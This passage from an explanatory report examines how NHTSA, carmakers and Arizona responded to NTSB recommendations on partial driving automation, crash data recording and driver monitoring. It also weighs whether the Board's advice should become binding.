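- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new cars, and to make the data readily available to at least the NTSB's investigators and its own staff.
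- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format and to require manufacturers to report crashes, incidents and miles driven with automation on.

NHTSA could not fully carry out the second recommendation until its parent department had acted on the first. The mileage in H-17-40 was needed to turn a count of crashes into a crash rate.

By 2020 neither USDOT nor NHTSA had begun suitable work, and the Board rated all three "Open—Unacceptable Response". The following year NHTSA did part of what the Board had asked for in H-17-40. Its Standing General Order required companies to report serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a hospital visit or an airbag deployment, if a Level 2 system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash.

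The NTSB supported the order and accepted that it addressed many elements of H-17-40. But a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data its cars transmitted. Ford had not designed its data collection to detect reportable crashes, and the data its cars sent did not show whether an airbag had deployed. The gap may therefore partly reflect how well each company detects crashes, and the NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses some crashes.

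The order also did not require cars to record anything. In 2022 NHTSA proposed changes to its rule on event data recorders, the devices that store data from the seconds around a crash, and the NTSB urged the agency to include driving automation. The final rule, published in December 2024, left out automation but extended the recording time before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the sampling rate from two to ten times a second.

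NHTSA had planned to deal with that separately. The government's autumn 2024 list of planned regulations included an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on recording data from partial automation. Such a notice asks for comments before an agency proposes a rule, so a binding requirement was still some way off. NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025.

In March 2026 the Board closed all three recommendations as "Closed—Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and replaced them with H-26-3. The new recommendation is easier to act on because it goes to NHTSA alone, without having to wait for USDOT to define anything, and names the regulation to amend. It also lists the minimum data cars should record: whether the system was available, whether it was engaged or would not engage, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in it or in related safety systems.

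However, neither H-26-3 nor any of the other five new recommendations in the Ford report includes the original request for mileage. H-26-3 also omits the earlier wording about making the data readily available to investigators, although the NTSB listed poor access among its reasons for finding the reporting order inadequate. A superseding recommendation is supposed to include the necessary elements of the old one, but here the Board seems to have settled for a smaller request that NHTSA might be more likely to grant.

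The Board also rated H-26-3 "Open—Unacceptable Response" on the day it adopted the recommendation. New recommendations normally start at "Await Response", though the members can vote for another rating. NHTSA could fairly object that it had not yet had a chance to answer this request, but the normal rating would have made a nine-year dispute look new and given NHTSA a clean record just because the Board had rewritten its recommendation.

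### Why the driver monitoring recommendations closed as acceptable

After investigating the Mountain View crash, the Board made three recommendations in 2020 about driver monitoring systems. It asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for these systems with SAE International (H-20-3), and asked SAE to work with NHTSA on the same task (H-20-7). It also asked NHTSA to require systems that met the standards in all new Level 2 cars (H-20-4).

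NHTSA replied in June 2020 that it was continuing its research and had liaisons on two SAE committees examining driver monitoring. In 2021 the Board rated both recommendations to NHTSA "Open—Acceptable Response". The next year NHTSA included driver monitoring among the emerging technologies in a ten-year plan for its new-car safety ratings. The NTSB objected that such systems were "far from novel technologies" and that many cars already had them.

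By July 2025 the joint effort had failed. NHTSA staff told NTSB investigators that SAE had shown little interest in developing standards, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to develop them alone. In November NHTSA presented early research results at a public meeting.

The NTSB acknowledged in its Ford report that NHTSA had "not yet made regulatory progress" on standards, but it closed H-20-3 and H-20-4 as "Closed—Acceptable Action/Superseded", citing the continuing research. NHTSA had neither set a standard nor required carmakers to meet one. Under the NTSB's definitions, "acceptable" for a superseded recommendation means only that the recipient's response was satisfactory when the Board replaced it. Someone who saw the label in the database could easily conclude that NHTSA had done what the NTSB recommended. In the replacement, H-26-4, the NTSB directly asks NHTSA for a driver monitoring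 requirement. Its initial status was "Open—Await Response".

SAE never replied to the NTSB about recommendation H-20-7. The Board kept it at "Await Response" until March 2026, then classified it "Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received". As a private body, SAE was free to ignore the letter. Its committees may still have worked on driver monitoring without telling the NTSB.

Oddly, NHTSA got a worse rating for crash data, where it had set up a reporting scheme, than for driver monitoring, where it had produced only research. The most likely explanation is that the Board was judging whether NHTSA was still making progress. The driver monitoring research was continuing, but NHTSA had abandoned its plan for a rule on automation data. In the Ford report, the Board closed six older recommendations in all, none of which the recipients had fully carried out.

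### Why the yearly totals give no compliance rate

For 2025, the NTSB reports 131 recommendations issued across all kinds of transport, 67 closed as acceptable and 9 closed as unacceptable. Dividing 67 by 131 doesn't give the share of recommendations that recipients carry out, because the NTSB counts a new recommendation once, however many recipients it has, but counts closures by recipient. A recommendation to six carmakers would add one to the number issued and could eventually add six to the number closed as acceptable. Closure also usually takes several years, so most of the 67 probably relate to recommendations from before 2025.

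Comparing only the two closure figures avoids those problems and shows that 88% of closures were acceptable. That percentage is flattering because it leaves out every recommendation that is still open, including those on which the recipient and the Board have disagreed for years. The three requests for crash data, for example, would not have appeared in either closure figure between 2020 and 2025, although the Board considered all three responses unacceptable throughout.

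The closure labels can also overstate how much an agency has done. In the Ford report, the Board closed four recommendations to NHTSA, two as acceptable and two as unacceptable. Counting the labels gives a success rate of 50%, but NHTSA had not set the driver monitoring standard or required cars to record automation data, and its reporting scheme covered only part of what the Board had requested in H-17-40.

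The totals also combine different kinds of tasks. De Havilland could satisfy the Board by revising a manual and writing to operators, while NHTSA would have to write a federal regulation. A better way to measure results in road safety would be to follow every highway recommendation sent to NHTSA over several years until it closed, then compare the outcome with what cars were required to do by then. The NTSB's public database, CAROL, makes this possible because it covers every recommendation and can be searched by recipient, status and correspondence text.

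## Why recommendations on driving automation could go unheeded

Carmakers and states do not have to answer the NTSB's recommendations, and NHTSA can answer by explaining why it won't act. Some recipients of the Board's main recommendations on driving automation have not answered, and others have refused to act. Most of the changes that did happen relied on NHTSA's legal powers or on European law.

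### The carmakers

In the Williston crash of May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. He was using Autopilot in conditions Tesla had not designed it for. The car monitored his attention by measuring the turning force he applied to the steering wheel. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected that force for a total of 25 seconds.

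In September 2017 the Board sent two recommendations to the six companies that then sold Level 2 cars: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla. In H-17-41, it asked them to limit their systems to the conditions the systems were designed for. A car could do this by checking its position on a map and keeping the system off on the wrong kind of road. In H-17-42, the Board asked for a better way to sense whether drivers were paying attention and to alert those who were not. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention, because the driver may be looking at a phone.

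Tesla said it would evaluate the recommendations, according to Fortune (2017). The other five companies replied by describing what they would do, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. Two years later, Fortune (2019) reported that the Board had rated those five responses acceptable and was still waiting for Tesla's. By February 2021, the Board had rated Tesla unacceptable on both recommendations, according to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021).

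Tesla argued to the NTSB, though not in an official reply, that limits on where a system can operate do not apply at Level 2, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This follows naturally from the definition of Level 2, since a driver who must watch the road throughout can presumably also judge whether it is suitable, as people do with ordinary cruise control.

But the argument assumes that drivers understand what the system can't do, and many don't. The NTSB cites a survey of Level 2 owners by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Depending on the manufacturer, between 12% and 52% of owners were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Under SAE's own standard, Level 2 systems have limited operating conditions.

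On 25 October 2021, Homendy wrote to Musk, objecting that Tesla had begun letting customers try a test version of Full Self-Driving without fixing "the very design shortcomings" involved in earlier fatal crashes (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). If Musk was serious about safety, she wrote, he should complete action on the recommendations from four years earlier. Tesla had still never officially responded to them, according to Insurance Journal.

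Tesla is almost certainly the one carmaker that the Board still rated unacceptable on H-17-42 in March 2026, because it was the only one of the six with that rating in 2021. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a web page updated on 21 April 2026, gives each recommendation only one status, an acceptable one. For H-17-41 that status is "Open – Acceptable Action", probably a slip for the standard "Acceptable Response". The Board also still lists the other five companies' work on H-17-42 as open, more than eight years after they received the recommendation.

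### NHTSA's objections

In recommendation H-17-38, also from the Williston investigation, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers confined Level 2 systems to suitable conditions. In a June 2020 letter, NHTSA (2020) called this "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the available technology.

NHTSA gave several reasons in the letter. Suitable conditions depend on speed, road type, weather, light and traffic, and each carmaker handles these differently. Carmakers can also change their systems after sale through software updates. By law, federal vehicle standards must be objective and practicable, and manufacturers certify their own compliance, so they need to be able to tell whether a car passes. NHTSA did not think a single method could meet these requirements for every system on the market. It also pointed out that automation restricted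 to mapped highways might not engage on a test track, where engineers could safely test its other limits.

These are good objections to a universal test, but NHTSA could have started with a narrower one, such as checking whether a system designed for motorways can be engaged on other roads. A special test mode might also solve the test-track problem. In 2024 Ford made the monitoring system in a parked car behave as though BlueCruise were on, and NHTSA could ask carmakers for a similar mode.

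NHTSA has since written an objective standard for a related technology. Its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking requires cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and most new cars must comply from September 2029. Whether a car stops in time is much easier to measure than whether its design discourages misuse, so the rule doesn't fully answer NHTSA's objections to H-17-38.

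In the same letter, NHTSA rejected H-20-2, a recommendation from the Mountain View investigation. The Board had asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits, foreseeable misuse and use outside its intended conditions posed an unreasonable risk. NHTSA replied that it had not found that a defect investigation was warranted. It said Level 2 systems needed an attentive driver and were not meant to stop drivers from breaking the law. Its position was close to Tesla's. NHTSA asked the Board to close both H-17-38 and H-20-2 as "Reconsidered", which would have meant that the Board accepted its reasons.

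The NTSB called NHTSA's reliance on defect enforcement "misguided" because it meant waiting for problems to occur. It also cited NHTSA's 2016 enforcement guidance, under which a system that lets drivers give up control but fails to allow for foreseeable inattention "may be an unreasonable risk to safety". So NHTSA had a legal basis for investigating Autopilot when it declined to do so in 2020.

### Testing on public roads

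In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over when needed, was distracted. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, without fully replacing them. No federal standard required either system.

In its guidance at the time, NHTSA encouraged developers to submit safety self-assessment reports covering 12 subjects, including cybersecurity and how the vehicle should behave after a crash. Because the reports were voluntary and NHTSA did not evaluate them, many contained little useful technical information. In recommendation H-19-47, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require developers to submit a report before testing on public roads. In H-19-48, it asked NHTSA to evaluate the reports and check that the developers' plans included safeguards,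 such as monitoring of the safety driver.

A crash in Las Vegas had already shown the risk of accepting a developer's assurances. The operator of an automated shuttle had told NHTSA that attendants would be able to take control. When the shuttle had a minor crash on its first day, the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller.

In April 2026 the Board still rated NHTSA's responses to H-19-47 and H-19-48 unacceptable, along with its response to H-20-10, which asked NHTSA to examine how well the self-assessment reports dealt with school buses. Waymo's robotaxis later passed stopped school buses in Austin. A review of Waymo's plans would have required the company to explain beforehand how its vehicles would handle school buses, though it might not have caught the problem.

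The Board also made two recommendations to Arizona, which imposed few restrictions on testing. In H-19-49, it asked the state to require an application from each developer with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. In H-19-50, it asked the state to set up a group of experts to evaluate those applications. In April 2026, more than six years after making the recommendations, the NTSB was still awaiting a response to both. Arizona may not have wanted to discourage developers from testing there.

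The Board had more success with a similar recommendation, H-19-51, to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials. It closed that recommendation as acceptable in December 2020. But the association only had to encourage states to adopt such procedures, while Arizona would have had to impose them on companies.

### What changed, and who changed it

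NHTSA opened a defect investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, 14 months after telling the NTSB that it saw no need for one. It cited 12 crashes in which Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles, and it sent Tesla an 11-page letter of questions that the company was legally required to answer. Tesla had left the NTSB's recommendations unanswered for four years, but it sent NHTSA a partial response by the October deadline, as Krisher reported.

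NHTSA eventually analysed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally disengaged the automatic steering, and in 145 it left the road in slippery conditions. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The agency concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for such a permissive system.

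Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, though it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*. The software update made alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers engaged automatic steering outside controlled-access highways. It could also suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update fell short of recommendation H-17-41 because the car could still steer itself on roads outside the system's intended conditions.

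NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that nearly 99% of the cars had received the update by the end of 2025, but it is less clear whether the update worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query after identifying 20 crashes in updated cars. The agency noted in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Investigators then told Tesla that they could find no difference between the driver warnings before and after the recall. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

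The order of events alone can't establish that the NTSB's reports led to the recall, though the reports may have influenced NHTSA's thinking about misuse. The Board had criticised the same weaknesses in 2017, and H-20-2 asked for much the same investigation as the one NHTSA later opened. The Board now rates NHTSA's response to H-20-2 acceptable. But NHTSA had refused that request, and it justified its later investigation by pointing to new crashes. Its summary of the investigation doesn't mention the NTSB. A new administration had also taken office in January 2021.

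The same caution applies to the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued four years after the NTSB had asked for crash reporting. NHTSA said it wanted the reports to help it find defects, and it can also enforce the order. By October 2025 it had opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

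Ford limited hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver's gaze, two safeguards that the Board wanted. Ford had never received H-17-41 or H-17-42, because it did not make Level 2 cars when the Board issued them. Its engineers may have read the NTSB's recommendations to other companies or reached the same conclusions independently. The highway limit applies only to the hands-free mode. BlueCruise's other mode, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, works on most roads with suitable lane markings and at up to 113 mph.

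European regulators have gone further. Since July 2024, all new passenger cars in the European Union have had to record the status of their safety systems for 30 seconds before a crash. The rule does not explicitly mention partial automation, but the NTSB says the rule effectively covers it by including adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. The EU has also required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026.

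Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, sets a more detailed test for cars seeking its top ratings. A car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The Ford driver in San Antonio looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash. A system that met Euro NCAP's test would probably have classed him as distracted just before impact, but Ford's did not.

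In 2026, the NTSB cited European requirements to argue for American ones. Nothing in its account suggests that its own recommendations led to the European rules; if anything, the European rules influenced the Board.

### The 2026 recommendations

Besides H-26-3 on data recording, the Ford investigation produced five new recommendations.

| Recommendation | Recipient | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | USDOT | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, covering driver engagement, misuse, maximum speeds and the use of other safety features |
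| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of crashes that the Standing General Order covers |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that detects repeated short glances away and phones held in the driver's line of sight, with alerts timed to limit looking away |
| H-26-5 | Ford | Give new cars driver monitoring with the same abilities |
| H-26-6 | Ford | Keep automatic emergency braking on during BlueCruise use in new cars, and set speed tolerances that suit the system and the road |

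H-26-1 may be the easiest for the government to accept, because it calls only for guidelines. NHTSA's 2013 guidelines on distraction from in-car devices became an accepted industry reference without being binding. USDOT has also issued four versions of its automated vehicle policy, but they cover only Levels 3 to 5.

The two recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, so Ford could satisfy the Board without changing any Mach-E already on the road. NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, by contrast, led to an update for about two million existing cars.

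The NTSB had requested replies by 13 July. Three days later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported on NHTSA's plans for new rules. Morrison, its administrator, wanted to define the "behavioral competencies" that autonomous vehicles need and create tests for them before President Trump's term ends. He wanted manufacturers to know with certainty whether their vehicles complied. NHTSA had raised the same concern about objective standards in 2020. The agency had also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles.

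Binding tests of how autonomous vehicles behave could achieve more than the self-assessment reports in H-19-47, but they would not address driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, for which NHTSA was still relying on defect investigations. In March 2026, NHTSA moved its investigation of Full Self-Driving to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

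### Should the NTSB's advice be binding?

The best argument for binding power is probably the March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, where a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot in circumstances very similar to those at Williston. The Board listed NHTSA's failure to develop the verification method in H-17-38 as a contributing factor. If Tesla had been forced to comply with H-17-41 in 2017, Autopilot might not have been available on that road.

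Congress could let the Board order such changes, but H-17-41 and H-17-42 would have made poor orders because they describe what a carmaker should achieve without a test for whether it has done so. The Board would need staff to write those tests and weigh their costs, and it would be imposing rules on an industry because of a few selected crashes. Companies would also expect to challenge its orders in court, which could mean litigating findings that courts currently decline to review.

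Cooperation might suffer too. The NTSB needed Ford's help even to establish that BlueCruise was on, and engineers might be less forthcoming if their answers could lead directly to an order against their employer. Companies may be more guarded with an agency that has such powers. When Tesla responded to NHTSA in 2021, for example, it asked the agency to keep the entire submission confidential.

If the NTSB wrote vehicle rules, it would also have to investigate crashes that its own rules had failed to prevent. Congress separated it from USDOT in 1974 to avoid that sort of conflict. Its officials can criticize federal vehicle rules more easily because another agency writes them. At the meeting on the Ford crashes, Homendy, in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles*, blamed insufficient federal oversight for "catastrophic outcomes". She also called it "simply unacceptable" that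 a car with no collision-prevention technology could earn five stars in the government's safety ratings.

Alternatively, Congress could leave rule-making to NHTSA but require it to act on the Board's recommendations by a deadline. This would keep investigation and rule-making separate and make delay harder, but an earlier deadline for a rule on drunk driving suggests that it might not work. In November 2021 Congress gave USDOT three years to require technology in new cars that prevents impaired driving, which the NTSB also recommends. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000. It missed the deadline, and its 2025 regulatory agenda gave November 2026 as the date for finishing its analysis of the comments, with no date for a proposed rule. NHTSA would probably miss deadlines triggered by the Board's recommendations too, unless someone could enforce them in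 court. The requirement would also let the Board determine much of NHTSA's workload through its choice of which crashes to investigate.

A more modest reform would require companies and states to reply to recommendations, as the Secretary of Transportation already must. They could still reject a recommendation, but they would have to give reasons. Tesla would then have had to defend its view of Level 2 systems publicly within months of the Williston report, well before the crash at Delray Beach.
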